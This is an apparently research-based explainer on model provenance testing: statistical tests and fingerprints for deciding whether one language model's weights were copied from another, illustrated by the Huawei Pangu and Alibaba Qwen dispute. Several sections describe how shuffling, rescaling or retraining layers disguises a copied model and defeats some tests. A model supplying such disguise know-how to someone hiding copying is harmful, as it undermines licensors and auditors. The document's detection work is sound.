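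Some algebra shows how this could work. For the weights of one layer, written as long vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\|a - b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a \cdot b.$$

The first two terms depend only on how large each model's weights are, so the evidence of copying is in the third term, which is large when corresponding weights agree. Shuffling a model's units changes the order of its weights but not their sizes. The first two terms are therefore the same for the original and its shuffled copies, and any difference between their distances from the other model must come from the third.

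Suppose that a parent's weights have length 100, a heavily trained derivative's have length 110, and their cosine similarity is 0.7. The distance between them is about 82. Two independent models with weights of length 50 and a cosine similarity near zero are only about 71 apart, so the independent pair looks closer by raw distance. But shuffling the parent would lower the cosine similarity to about zero and raise the first distance to about 149, whereas shuffling one of the independent models would leave the second distance near 71. Only the distance between the parent and its derivative is much smaller than shuffling would produce.

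Shuffling also accounts for similarities shared by all models of a given design. For example, the scaling weights in normalization layers are often mostly positive, so any two models will agree on them to some extent. The shuffled copies agree to a similar extent, so this agreement doesn't count as evidence that the models are related.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI publicly accused Huawei of building a model from one of Alibaba's, based on an uncalibrated similarity score. Huawei had released the weights of the model, Pangu Pro MoE, on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Pangu is a mixture of experts, meaning that each block contains many alternative MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them. Four days after the release, HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub. The group's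 paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argued that Huawei had made Pangu by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which means converting the finished model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

Each block's attention layer has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the entries in each matrix, which gave them four curves per model showing how the spread of the weights changes from the first block to the last. They rescaled each curve to have mean 0 and variance 1, stretched the shorter one if the models had different depths, and computed the correlation between corresponding curves. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 (query), 0.928 (key), 0.939 (value) and 0.973 (output), averaging 0.927.

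Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models with one another to show that this was unusual. Most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and those within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Several known derivatives, including a Qwen model that Alibaba itself had upcycled, had curves that nearly coincided with their parents' or stayed very similar. Yoon and colleagues also found that the MLP matrices of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had similar curves. They called the probability of such a match between independent models "extremely low" but didn't calculate it.

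The twelve models provide a background for comparison, but a few dozen overlapping pairs, some of them from one developer, can't establish how often independent models would reach 0.927. Yoon and colleagues mention computing p-values for their correlations, but the usual p-value assumes that the values at successive layers are unrelated to each other. In real networks these values often follow a smooth trend, and two smooth trends in the same direction tend to correlate strongly. For example, the numbers from 1 to 48 have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares.

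Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that it had developed and trained the model independently. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes its statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei also said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, and had properly licensed and marked any open-source components. The point about open-source components answered another part of the accusation, that Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team, which HonestAGI had found (Zhang, 2025). The notice is evidence that Huawei reused some code, which it could have done whether or not it trained the weights independently.

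The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that the argument took place in the international press without any neutral party able to repeat the analysis.

### How unusual is 0.927?

Later measurements conflict. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) computed HonestAGI's score for 27 pairs of models. The models in each pair came from different developers and had no common base model. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, the top of HonestAGI's typical range. Five scored above 0.927, the score for Pangu and Qwen, including Llama 2 7B with DeepSeek LLM 7B (0.956) and Llama 3.1 8B with Mistral 7B (0.952). If the 27 pairs are used as a makeshift null distribution, the p-value for Pangu and Qwen would be (1 + 5)/(27 + 1), or about 0.21, which is no evidence of copying.

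However, Chen and colleagues also introduced a score of their own, called Trace, and it gives a very different picture of the same pairs. For each weight matrix $W$, they compute

$$t(W) = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. They then correlate the resulting curves across layers, much as HonestAGI did. On the 27 independent pairs, Trace averaged 0.311 and never exceeded 0.622.

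This is puzzling, because the two scores measure almost the same thing. The sum of a matrix's squared singular values equals the sum of its squared entries. For an $m \times n$ matrix whose entries average about zero, $t(W)$ is therefore approximately $\sqrt{mn}$ times the standard deviation of the entries. The factor $\sqrt{mn}$ is normally the same in every layer, so it doesn't affect a correlation. The main remaining difference is that Trace averages over the three MLP matrices as well as the four attention matrices. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B score 0.931 on HonestAGI's measure and 0.226 on Trace. The MLP matrices alone could explain this gap only if their correlations averaged about −0.71. It seems more likely that Chen and colleagues' code for the older measure differs from HonestAGI's description.

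If so, the Trace scores are the better guide, and 0.927 is well above anything in the independent group. But models that merely share a recipe can score this high too. Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 2.8B, two sizes of one model family that its developers trained separately, score 0.930 on Trace. Pangu and Qwen come from different companies, so a shared recipe is a less natural explanation for their score, but the published numbers don't rule it out.

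A score of 0.927 also doesn't look like that of an ordinary fine-tune, since all 20 known derivatives in Chen and colleagues' collection score at least 0.997 on both measures. But none of those derivatives is known to have been trained on anything close to the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei reported for Pangu, and that much training might well have lowered the correlation. The score is therefore hard to interpret in either direction. The exact tests can't determine whether the models are independent, because they require both models to have the same architecture.

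### Spectral fingerprints

Chen and colleagues designed Trace to sort pairs of models into three groups, using 57 pairs of real models. They had the 27 independent pairs, 10 "same-series" pairs (mostly different sizes of one model family), and 20 "shared-base" pairs (one model is a fine-tune of the other). They doubled the collection by adding a little random noise to every model's weights.

Accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random pair from the more closely related group scores higher than a random pair from the other group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Trace had an AUC of 0.850 in separating same-series pairs from independent ones, and HonestAGI's measure had an AUC of 0.655. Both had an AUC of 1.000 in separating shared-base pairs from same-series pairs.

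Only the second comparison matters for detecting copies. Different sizes of a model usually start from separate random initializations, so most same-series pairs would count as independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition. Trace still gives them higher scores (0.650 on average, against 0.311) because it responds to shared architecture and training methods. This helps in guessing which company made a model, but it causes false positives in a dispute over copying.

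Some of the same-series pairs may also be mislabelled for this purpose. Chen and colleagues ran an older method, AWM, which lines up the two models' layers and then compares their attention weights. Almost every same-series pair scored below 0.1, but Mistral 7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8×7B scored 0.667, which suggests that these two share weights as well as a developer.

Trace is also less stable than its AUC implies. Adding noise left most scores, including the shared-base scores, almost unchanged, but the score fell from 0.617 to 0.029 for the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Gemma models and from 0.868 to 0.426 for Mistral and Mixtral.

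Chen and colleagues set the boundaries between their groups from the average scores of the labelled pairs and don't compute p-values. A new score can therefore be compared with those pairs, but it has no known false positive rate. The two groups that matter most are still clearly separated, since the highest same-series score was 0.930 and the lowest shared-base score was 0.997.

Their second score measures how far a derivative has moved from its parent, which the p-values in the 21-model experiment could not do. They take the 256 most important output directions of each weight matrix, measure how far fine-tuning has rotated the space these directions span, and average over the directions and layers that rotated most. A score of 1 means no rotation. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of Alpaca, a small instruction dataset, the score fell to 0.976, 0.935, 0.903 and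 0.889 respectively. Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 0.814. The official instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B scored only 0.208, although its Trace score was above 0.99.

### A scanner for public models

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA in response to Pangu and two disputes from 2024. In one, the makers of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tune, but volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up. In the other, Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Each investigation depended on someone with the right skills having time to do it. With modelDNA, anyone can enter the name of a public model and get a verdict in about two minutes.

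The tool avoids downloading the whole model. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, instead of about 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with stored samples from 37 base models. It combines four kinds of evidence:

- HonestAGI's curves of standard deviations
- the normalization weights and biases
- the largest singular values of selected matrices
- the cosine similarity between weights at the same positions in both models

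The last of these is often decisive, because fine-tuning leaves hidden units in place. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

A logistic regression turns this evidence into a probability that the suspect derives from a given base model. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above and labels a probability from 0.50 up to 0.90 suggestive but not conclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these cautious thresholds because they consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make.

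The tool was tested on 13 derivatives whose parentage their publishers had documented, and on 107 pairs of unrelated models. It identified the right parent all 13 times, with no false positives. The lowest probability it gave a true parent was 0.943, and the highest it gave an unrelated model was 0.660. The paper describes the inconclusive band as empty on these data, but 0.660 falls inside it. Two further models were left out of the scoring because the tool was expected to abstain on them. The tool found no match for one of these, SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had stretched a 32-layer network to 48 layers.

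Zero errors in 107 pairs is a good result for a single dispute, but it is weak evidence that the test would be reliable in a large search. A test with a true false positive rate of 2.8%, which is far too high for a search through all public models, would still make no errors on 107 pairs about one time in twenty.

The probability that modelDNA reports, unlike a p-value, depends on the pairs used to fit its regression. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the regression to artificial models they had generated. They advise trusting the rankings and verdicts more than the exact probabilities, because 13 real derivatives are too few to check whether a reported 95% is right 95% of the time.

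Their tool can also estimate the recipe of a merged model, which an independence test doesn't attempt. Let $y$ be the sampled weights of the merged model, $x_0$ those of the base model that its parents share, and $x_i$ those of the parents. Since merging is nearly linear,

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0),$$

and least squares recovers each parent's share $\beta_i$. Subtracting the base is essential. The parents are fine-tunes of one model and have nearly identical weights, so a regression on the weights themselves can't tell them apart, whereas the changes that separate fine-tuning runs made are usually almost unrelated. For Monarch-7B, whose author had published a mixture of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Even so, the tool declined to certify Monarch-7B as a merge. Two of its parents had changed in very similar ways, and the merging method had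 added so much noise that the mixture explained the weights only slightly better than the best single parent did.

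## Do the tests work when a copied model has been rearranged, pruned or partly retrained?

The exact tests require two models with the same architecture, and they can detect a copy only if its hidden units are still in their original order. Someone could reorder the units to hide a copy, or remove layers and units just to make the model smaller. Zhu and colleagues designed a different test for what they call the *unconstrained setting*, which makes no assumptions about architecture or training.

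### Different weights, same function

Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing its output. So does rescaling or changing coordinates in one part of the network, if another part cancels the effect. None of these changes requires training.

Rearranging, pruning or partly retraining a copied model greatly weakens simple comparisons of weights. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) computed the cosine similarity between all the weights of the first LLaMA 7B and those of other models. Ten derivatives scored at least 0.995, and four independent models scored at most 0.015. The scores separated the two groups completely, but this kind of score depends on the order of the units. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) repeated the comparison for instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 after shuffling the hidden units in their MLPs. In each case,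 the similarity to the base model lost more than 93% of its signal.

The exact tests fail in the same way. Zhu and colleagues applied a combination of changes to Llama 2 7B that left its outputs identical, then compared the result with the original. The p-value was 0.517 from matched weights and 0.323 from matched activations. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2 with the same changes had p-values between 0.24 and 0.86.

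These tests are still valid, but they have no power to detect a randomly shuffled copy, which they flag no more often than an independent model. A low p-value is therefore still strong evidence of copying, but a high one is weak evidence of independence if the suspect model's developer had a reason to hide copying.

### Matching the units twice

The robust test, which Zhu and colleagues call $\phi_{\text{MATCH}}$, matches the units of the two models twice, using different information each time, and checks whether the two matchings agree. The units therefore don't have to be in their original order.

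The tester runs the same text through both models (Zhu and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia) and records the gate activation $G_k \cdot x$ and the up-projection activation $U_k \cdot x$ of every hidden unit $k$ at every token. The tester matches the two models' units by their gate activations to get a matching $m_{\text{gate}}$, then by their up-projection activations to get $m_{\text{up}}$, and computes the rank correlation between the two matchings. The rest of the calculation works as in the exact test, with $m_{\text{up}}(i)$ in place of the original position $i$. If one model has fewer hidden units than the other, the tester pads its activations with rows of zeros.

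Suppose a layer has four units, and somebody copies it and moves units 1, 2, 3 and 4 to positions 3, 1, 4 and 2. The exact test compares the matching (3, 1, 4, 2) with the original order (1, 2, 3, 4). The squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is $1 - 60/60 = 0$, and the copy looks independent. The robust test compares two matchings with each other. Both are (3, 1, 4, 2), so their correlation is 1.

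The two matchings should change in the same way because the layer multiplies each unit's gate value by its up value. If two units compute $\sigma(a)\,b$ and $\sigma(c)\,d$, swapping only their gates produces $\sigma(c)\,b$ and $\sigma(a)\,d$, which is generally a different function. Someone who wants to preserve the model's behaviour therefore has to move each unit's gate and up rows together.

Zhu and colleagues conjecture that this holds "in general", but particular weights could be exceptions. For instance, two units with identical up rows and identical down columns could swap gates without changing the output. The conjecture also covers only reorderings, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge they can't list every change to a deep network's weights that would leave its output the same.

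### Is the result a p-value?

The proof behind the exact tests doesn't apply here. It uses shuffled copies of the known model to determine how independent models would score. Shuffling the known model's units changes $m_{\text{gate}}$ and $m_{\text{up}}$ in the same way, so only the order of the differences between the two matchings changes. Every shuffled copy therefore gets the same score as the original, and comparing them doesn't show how independent models would score.

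Without that proof, independent models could score low for a reason unrelated to copying. Two networks trained separately on similar text might both develop a unit for the same job, such as responding to French words. The two units would then have similar gate activations and similar up activations, so both matchings would pair them, and the test would count this as agreement.

Even slight agreement of this kind would be a problem. In a model with 32 layers of 14,336 units each, the combined output would typically be below one in a million if the matchings agreed on just 1% of the units in every layer and were otherwise random.

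In the experiments, the statistic behaved like a p-value on both the Llama-architecture models and the two OLMo models with the same recipe. On the 141 independent pairs of Llama-architecture models, its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, both for single layers (about 4,500 values) and after combination across layers. All 69 dependent pairs scored at most $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$.

However, the 21 models descend from only about half a dozen separately trained base models. The 141 pairs contain perhaps 15 to 21 distinct pairings of original training runs, and the rest repeat those pairings with fine-tunes. A sample this small can show that an output of 0.05 is roughly as rare as it should be, but not that an output of $10^{-10}$ occurs once in ten billion independent pairs. Zhu and colleagues say it is an open question whether exact p-values are possible in the unconstrained setting.

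### Retraining a layer from scratch

Nobody can list all the changes that preserve a model's output, so Zhu and colleagues used training to produce changes they hadn't thought of. They replaced one MLP in Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, with a randomly initialized MLP of twice the width. They trained the new MLP for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old one's outputs on random inputs. Then they used the robust test to compare that layer with the corresponding layer of Llama 2. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers, leaving the others unchanged each time.

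The reasoning is that if many settings of the weights could both reproduce the layer and fool the test, training from a random start should be about as likely to find one of those as to find something close to the original. It never did. Some of the results were:

| Retrained layer | Final error of the new MLP | Output of $\phi_{\text{MATCH}}$ on that layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (strongest result) | 0.0026 | $10^{-614}$ |
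| 1 | 0.0048 | $10^{-479}$ |
| 32 | 0.0114 | $10^{-174}$ |
| 31 (weakest result) | 2.313 | $10^{-26.4}$ |

Layer 31 is also the only layer where the retrained MLP was a poor substitute for the original, with a final error almost 200 times the next highest. The weak result there may have occurred because the retraining failed to reproduce the layer, rather than because it hid the copying from the test.

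The retraining was still a mild attack because its only goal was to reproduce the layer. A determined adversary could also train the model to evade the test. Zhu and colleagues describe the adversary they simulated as only somewhat strong.

In this experiment, a retrained layer starts from fresh random weights and learns from the old layer's outputs, so it is a distilled copy of that layer. Zhu and colleagues define independence in a way that makes a distilled model independent of its teacher, yet the robust test gave every retrained layer a value close to zero. So on a single layer, the test can respond to what the layer has learned as well as to where its weights came from. This is unlikely to matter for ordinary distillation, because a student trained only on its teacher's text has no access to the outputs of individual layers.

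The same property makes it possible to test models without gated MLPs. GPT-2's older design has no gate, so its units can't be matched in two ways. Zhu and colleagues trained a gated MLP to imitate the first MLP of each model and ran the robust test on these proxies. GPT-2 scored between $10^{-75}$ and $10^{-60}$ against two of its fine-tunes and distilgpt2. Three pairs of independent models scored 0.359, 0.481 and 0.770. The scores separate the two groups clearly, but three independent pairs are too few to show that the proxies control the false positive rate.

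### Tracing pruned and spliced models

The robust test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another. Zhu and colleagues call this *localized testing*, and they used it to work out how Meta had pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.2-1B. The 8B model has 32 blocks with 14,336 hidden units each. The 3B model has 28 blocks and the 1B model has 16, with 8,192 hidden units per block in both.

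The researchers compared every block of the 8B model with every block of the 3B model, in 896 comparisons, and counted a result below $10^{-4}$ as a match. If the outputs behave like p-values, chance alone would produce about 0.09 matches. All 28 blocks of the 3B model matched a block of the 8B model, in the same order. The 8B model's unmatched blocks were 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta appears to have removed every sixth block, starting with block 11. Such a regular pattern would be very unlikely if the matches were noise.

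Matching individual units also shows how Meta narrowed the first block. The 8,192 units it kept come from throughout the original 14,336, rather than from the beginning of the list.

The test was less successful with the 1B model, where it found partners for all 16 blocks except 12, 13 and 14. It did better on models that other developers had pruned from Llama 2 7B, matching all 32 blocks of Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B and 23 of the 24 blocks of the 1.3B version.

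Models can also share some parts and not others. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid that takes some of its layers from Mistral 7B and combines them with layers of a different design. For this pair, Zhu and colleagues used the order-based matching from the exact tests instead of the robust test, and applied it to one matrix at a time. These are the results for the embedding table and the first block:

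| Matrix | p-value |
|---|---|
| Embedding table | $1.6 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Attention query | $6.2 \times 10^{-190}$ |
| Attention key | $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Attention value | $1.6 \times 10^{-114}$ |
| Attention output | 0.010 |
| MLP gate projection | 0.517 |
| MLP up projection | 0.716 |
| MLP down projection | $6.0 \times 10^{-80}$ |

The embedding table and most of the attention matrices were probably shared. Among the MLP matrices, only the down projection matches, which is odd because a developer who reuses an MLP would normally take all three. Zhu and colleagues don't explain this.

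### Fingerprints that ignore the order

Instead of matching units, a tester can compute something from the weights that doesn't change when the units move. Zeng and colleagues did this in HuRef, which predates the robust test. Some pairs of matrices affect the output only through their product. If somebody alters one matrix and makes an offsetting change to the other, the product stays the same. One of HuRef's three fingerprints is, in Zhu and colleagues' notation,

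$$M_a = E\,W_Q^T W_K\,E^T,$$

where $E$ is the embedding table, with one row per token, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices of an attention layer. The result is a table with a row and a column for each token. The vocabulary fixes the order of the tokens, so rearranging the inside of the network doesn't affect it. The other two fingerprints treat the remaining attention matrices and the MLP in a similar way.

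These fingerprints had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 for the LLaMA derivatives and at most 0.032 for independent models. The two lowest-scoring derivatives, Chinese-LLaMA and Chinese-Alpaca, had extensive further training in Chinese.

HuRef can also compare models whose owners won't publish the weights, provided the suspect model's owner cooperates. The owner computes the fingerprint privately, converts it into a picture of a dog, and publishes the picture with a cryptographic proof that the computation was honest. Models with the same base should produce similar dogs. In a study by Zeng and colleagues, 72 college-educated participants judged the pictures correctly 94.74% of the time.

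HuRef's fingerprints survive the output-preserving changes its designers listed, but Zhu and colleagues found other such changes that alter the fingerprints. Before these changes, two fine-tunes of Llama 2 scored between 0.988 and 1.0 against their parent on all three fingerprints. Afterwards, the two fine-tunes and a disguised copy of Llama 2 scored between 0.03 and 0.16, while three independent models scored between −0.01 and 0.13. The robust test still gave all three disguised models a value of at most $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$. HuRef doesn't state exactly which MLP matrices it uses, so Zhu and colleagues had to infer this for one of the fingerprints, which makes its scores slightly less certain.

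In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fingerprint each weight matrix $W$ with a single number, which measures how quickly the largest eigenvalues of $W^TW$ fall off. They prove that reordering, rotating or uniformly rescaling the matrix doesn't change this number. They compare two models by correlating these numbers across layers. Their proof doesn't cover every change that preserves a model's output, and the method gives a similarity score but no p-value.

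### Estimating the transformation between two models

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, try to recover the rearrangement itself and compute a p-value for it. Their method, MDIR, usually needs only the two models' embedding tables, $E$ and $E'$, restricted to the tokens in both vocabularies. Let $n$ be the number of columns in each table.

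1. Find the orthogonal matrix $\tilde U$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings $E$ as close as possible to $E'$. A standard matrix factorization, the polar decomposition of $E'^TE$, gives the answer directly.
2. Find the permutation matrix $P$ closest to $\tilde U$, by maximizing the trace $c = \mathrm{Tr}(P\tilde U^T)$. This is again a linear assignment problem. If $\tilde U$ is itself a permutation, $c$ equals $n$.
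3. Compute the p-value from

$$p \approx n!\; e^{-c^2/2}.$$

4. If the result is significant, repeat the procedure on other matrices to find out which layers correspond.

A close fit in step 1 would be poor evidence by itself. Two independent models may arrange their tokens in similar patterns because they learned from similar text, and a suitable rotation can bring those patterns together. When Zhu and colleagues tried to undo a disguise by solving for the best rotation, the same procedure also aligned independent models. MDIR's evidence is that the best rotation is almost a pure reordering, which should be extremely rare if the two models' coordinates are unrelated.

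The formula in step 3 gives how rarely a random rotation would produce a trace as large as $c$. For any one permutation $P$, the trace for a random rotation is approximately standard normal, so a value of $c$ or more has a probability of roughly $e^{-c^2/2}$. The factor $n!$ corrects for having picked the best of all $n!$ permutations.

Zhang and Goldstein tested a model whose vocabulary had changed. They discarded the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B ($n = 896$) and trained a new one from scratch for a different tokenizer, while the rest of the network started from its old weights. Since $896!$ is about $10^{2258}$, the trace has to exceed roughly 102 before the p-value drops below 1.

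| Tokens of training | Trace | p-value | Correctly matched columns, out of 896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | Not significant | 110 |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | $10^{-4750}$ | 828 |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | $10^{-11813}$ | 896 |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | $10^{-20806}$ | 896 |

The new table came to match the old one probably because the inherited layers were still set up to read each kind of information from its old column. The p-value also changes abruptly, falling from 1 to 0.001 as the trace rises by less than 0.1, so in practice MDIR works like a yes-or-no threshold on the trace.

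The p-value rests on stronger assumptions than the exact tests. Zhang and Goldstein assume that for unrelated models every rotation $\tilde U$ is equally likely. They prove this when one of the tables consists of independent Gaussian random numbers, as many tables do before training but not after it. The assumption would still hold after training with an optimizer that treats all rotations alike, as plain gradient descent does, but Adam treats only reorderings alike. Symmetry under reordering isn't enough, because step 2 gives the same trace whatever order the columns are in. Zhang and Goldstein argue that training with Adam should still largely follow the gradient, and they cite their results as support. Their formula is also only the leading term for large $n$ and omits an unknown constant.

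On LeaFBench, a public benchmark for fingerprinting methods, MDIR classified every pair correctly at any threshold between 0.001 and $10^{-125{,}105}$. The benchmark may not be very difficult, since HuRef reached an accuracy of 0.992 and HonestAGI's standard-deviation curves reached 0.996.

MDIR has also identified models with altered architectures, including SOLAR-10.7B, the stretched model whose origin Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner couldn't identify. MDIR showed that SOLAR consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by the last 24, so the middle 16 appear twice. *FNF* (2026), a paper on another fingerprint, calls this kind of reuse "weight repackaging" and notes that most fingerprinting methods assume a fixed structure.

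For Llama 3.2-1B, it agreed with the robust test on all 13 blocks that Zhu and colleagues had traced. It also traced the three missing blocks to blocks 24, 27 and 30 of the 8B model. These fit the pattern of the others, since Meta kept every third block from the 9th to the 30th. The robust test had therefore missed three inherited blocks.

Adding random noise to the embedding table doesn't stop MDIR from detecting a copy unless it also ruins the model. With noise as large as the weights, Llama 3.2-3B still had 99.2% of the maximum trace, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

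More deliberate changes can still defeat the method. Zhang and Goldstein say that it recovers many, but not all, combinations of changes that preserve the model's output. They also say that a non-significant result on the embedding tables doesn't rule out a shared origin.

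## What does a positive or negative result establish?

A low p-value from a weight test is evidence that two models started from the same random initialization. An accusation of copying usually also claims that the suspect model came from the known one, rather than the reverse, and that its developer had no right to use the weights. The p-value is not evidence for either claim. A high p-value is weaker evidence than a low one, because a model derived from the other can also produce a high p-value.

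### How many low p-values chance would produce

The more pairs a tester compares, the more low p-values will occur by chance. For the 141 independent pairs of Llama-architecture models, a threshold of 0.01 gives 141 × 0.01 = 1.41 expected false positives. If the pairs had no models in common, the probability of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.99^{141}$, or about 76%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false alarm among all 210 pairs at or below 1%, a tester would require a p-value of at most 0.01/210, or about $4.8 \times 10^{-5}$, from each pair. This works even though the pairs overlap. But PERMTEST with 99 shuffled copies can't return a p-value below 0.01, so at this threshold it would flag none of the 69 dependent pairs. To reach the threshold, it needs

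$$\frac{1}{T+1} \le \frac{0.01}{210}, \quad\text{so}\quad T \ge 20{,}999.$$

That is 212 times as many copies as Zhu and colleagues used, and it requires about 4.4 million distance calculations for the whole set. If even one copy scored higher than the original, the p-value would be 2/21,000 and the pair would miss the threshold.

A tester who only wants a shortlist can use the looser Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs instead of the probability of having any. With a limit of 5%, it accepts p-values of 0.01 if at least 42 of the 210 pairs have p-values that low, since 42 × 0.05/210 = 0.01. The 69 dependent pairs alone meet that condition. The looser rule is reasonable for a survey of many models, but a developer facing an accusation could fairly ask for the stricter one.

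Comparing all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face with one another would take about 1.7 trillion tests, which would put the Bonferroni threshold at about $6 \times 10^{-15}$. The matching tests give p-values near $10^{-308}$ for derivatives, still far below that threshold.

Correcting for multiple tests matters more when a result is borderline. In the comparison of StripedHyena with Mistral 7B, the attention output matrix had a p-value of 0.010, but it was one of eight matrices listed for the embedding table and first block. Multiplying by eight gives 0.08, which is weak evidence that this matrix was shared. The attention key matrix, with a p-value of $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$, remains significant after the same correction.

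### Which model came first

Llemma is a fine-tune of CodeLlama, while Vicuna 1.5 and CodeLlama are separate fine-tunes of Llama 2. The matching tests gave both pairs p-values too small for the computer to represent, so the results don't distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation. Zhang and Goldstein report a similar limitation for MDIR, which can show that three models are related but not which two are closest.

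*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) argues that similarity between two models can't establish who holds the rights to a model or whether anyone has infringed them, because both depend on which model was derived from the other. This direction also matters to security auditors, since vulnerabilities pass from a parent model to its fine-tunes but not back.

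A third model from the same family can help show which of two models is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) observes that separate fine-tuning runs usually move a parent's weights in nearly unrelated directions. If a parent is at the point (0, 0) and two fine-tunes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the directions from the parent to the fine-tunes are at right angles, and the cosine of that angle is 0. From the first fine-tune, the directions to the parent and the other fine-tune are only 45 degrees apart, and the cosine is 0.71. The paper's test computes this cosine from each of the two candidates, with the third model as a "witness", and chooses the candidate with the lower value as the parent.

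More generally, let $\rho$ be the cosine between the changes that fine-tuning made to the child and to the witness, and let $\lambda$ be the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The two values to compare are

$$\text{from the parent: } \rho, \qquad \text{from the child: } \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1 - 2\lambda\rho}}.$$

The parent has the lower value whenever $\rho < \lambda/2$. The rule can therefore fail for a child that has barely changed. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.08$, the value is 0.08 from the parent and 0.02 from the child, so the rule picks the child as the parent.

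Li and colleagues tested their method on 176 language models from 16 families, and it chose the right parent in 95.3% of decisions. It was less reliable at telling a parent–child pair from a pair of siblings, averaging 82.4% accuracy across the two types. They took the correct answers from descriptions on Hugging Face, and those descriptions may be wrong. The method subtracts weights position by position, so shuffling a copied model's hidden units would defeat it unless the tester first undid the shuffle.

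Ogawa and colleagues instead use output probabilities to infer which model is the parent. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and later fine-tunes tend to inherit the increase. A child should therefore fit everything its parent was fine-tuned on, plus one more task. On 25 family trees they built themselves, their method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when they used the actual training examples, compared with 17% or less for guessing. The tester needs to know every task used for fine-tuning in the family and to have every model in the tree. Developers in a dispute seldom provide all of this.

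### Evidence from outside the weights

Records can often settle what the weights leave open.

| Claim in dispute | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| The suspect came from the known model, not the reverse | Dated copies of both models, or dated cryptographic hashes of their weights |
| Both models came from a third | Tests of each model against the proposed ancestor, and each developer's earliest checkpoints |
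| The models only started from the same seed | Training logs with the seed and software versions, and checkpoints from the first steps |
| The developer broke a licence | The licence terms, any private agreement, and the way the developer released or labelled the model |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a developer saves during training. A developer who trained a model from scratch can produce a series of checkpoints that runs from random weights to the finished model. If the earliest checkpoint already matches another developer's finished model, the training started from that model or a close relative.

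A model's release date shows that its weights existed by then, but the developer may have had them for months. The firmest conclusion from dates is that a model made public before another's training began can't derive from that other model. A developer who doesn't want to release a model yet can publish a hash, a short code computed from the weights, and use it later to prove that the weights existed when the hash was published.

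Evidence about where a model's weights came from doesn't establish whether its developer broke a licence. Vicuna 1.5 is a publicly documented fine-tune of Llama 2, and Miqu became public through a leak. Both have extremely small p-values against the Llama 2 model of the same size, but neither p-value is evidence of whether the developer complied with Meta's terms. Zhang and Goldstein write that MDIR can provide evidence of possible copying, but that they did not design it to make direct accusations.

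### Two developers with the same seed

Two developers who use the same code and random seed may begin training with identical weights, even if nobody copied any weights. This is because a random number generator produces the same sequence of numbers each time it starts from the same seed.

Zhang and Goldstein tested what happens to such models. They created two sets of starting weights, from seeds 2 and 3, for a model with 291 million parameters. They then trained each set separately on two datasets, one of general web text (12.05 billion tokens) and one of mathematical text (4.61 billion tokens). The resulting four models form six pairs:

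| Pairs | Seed | Training data | Result of comparing the embedding tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Same | Different | Clear match |
| 2 | Different | Same | No significant match |
| 2 | Different | Different | No significant match |

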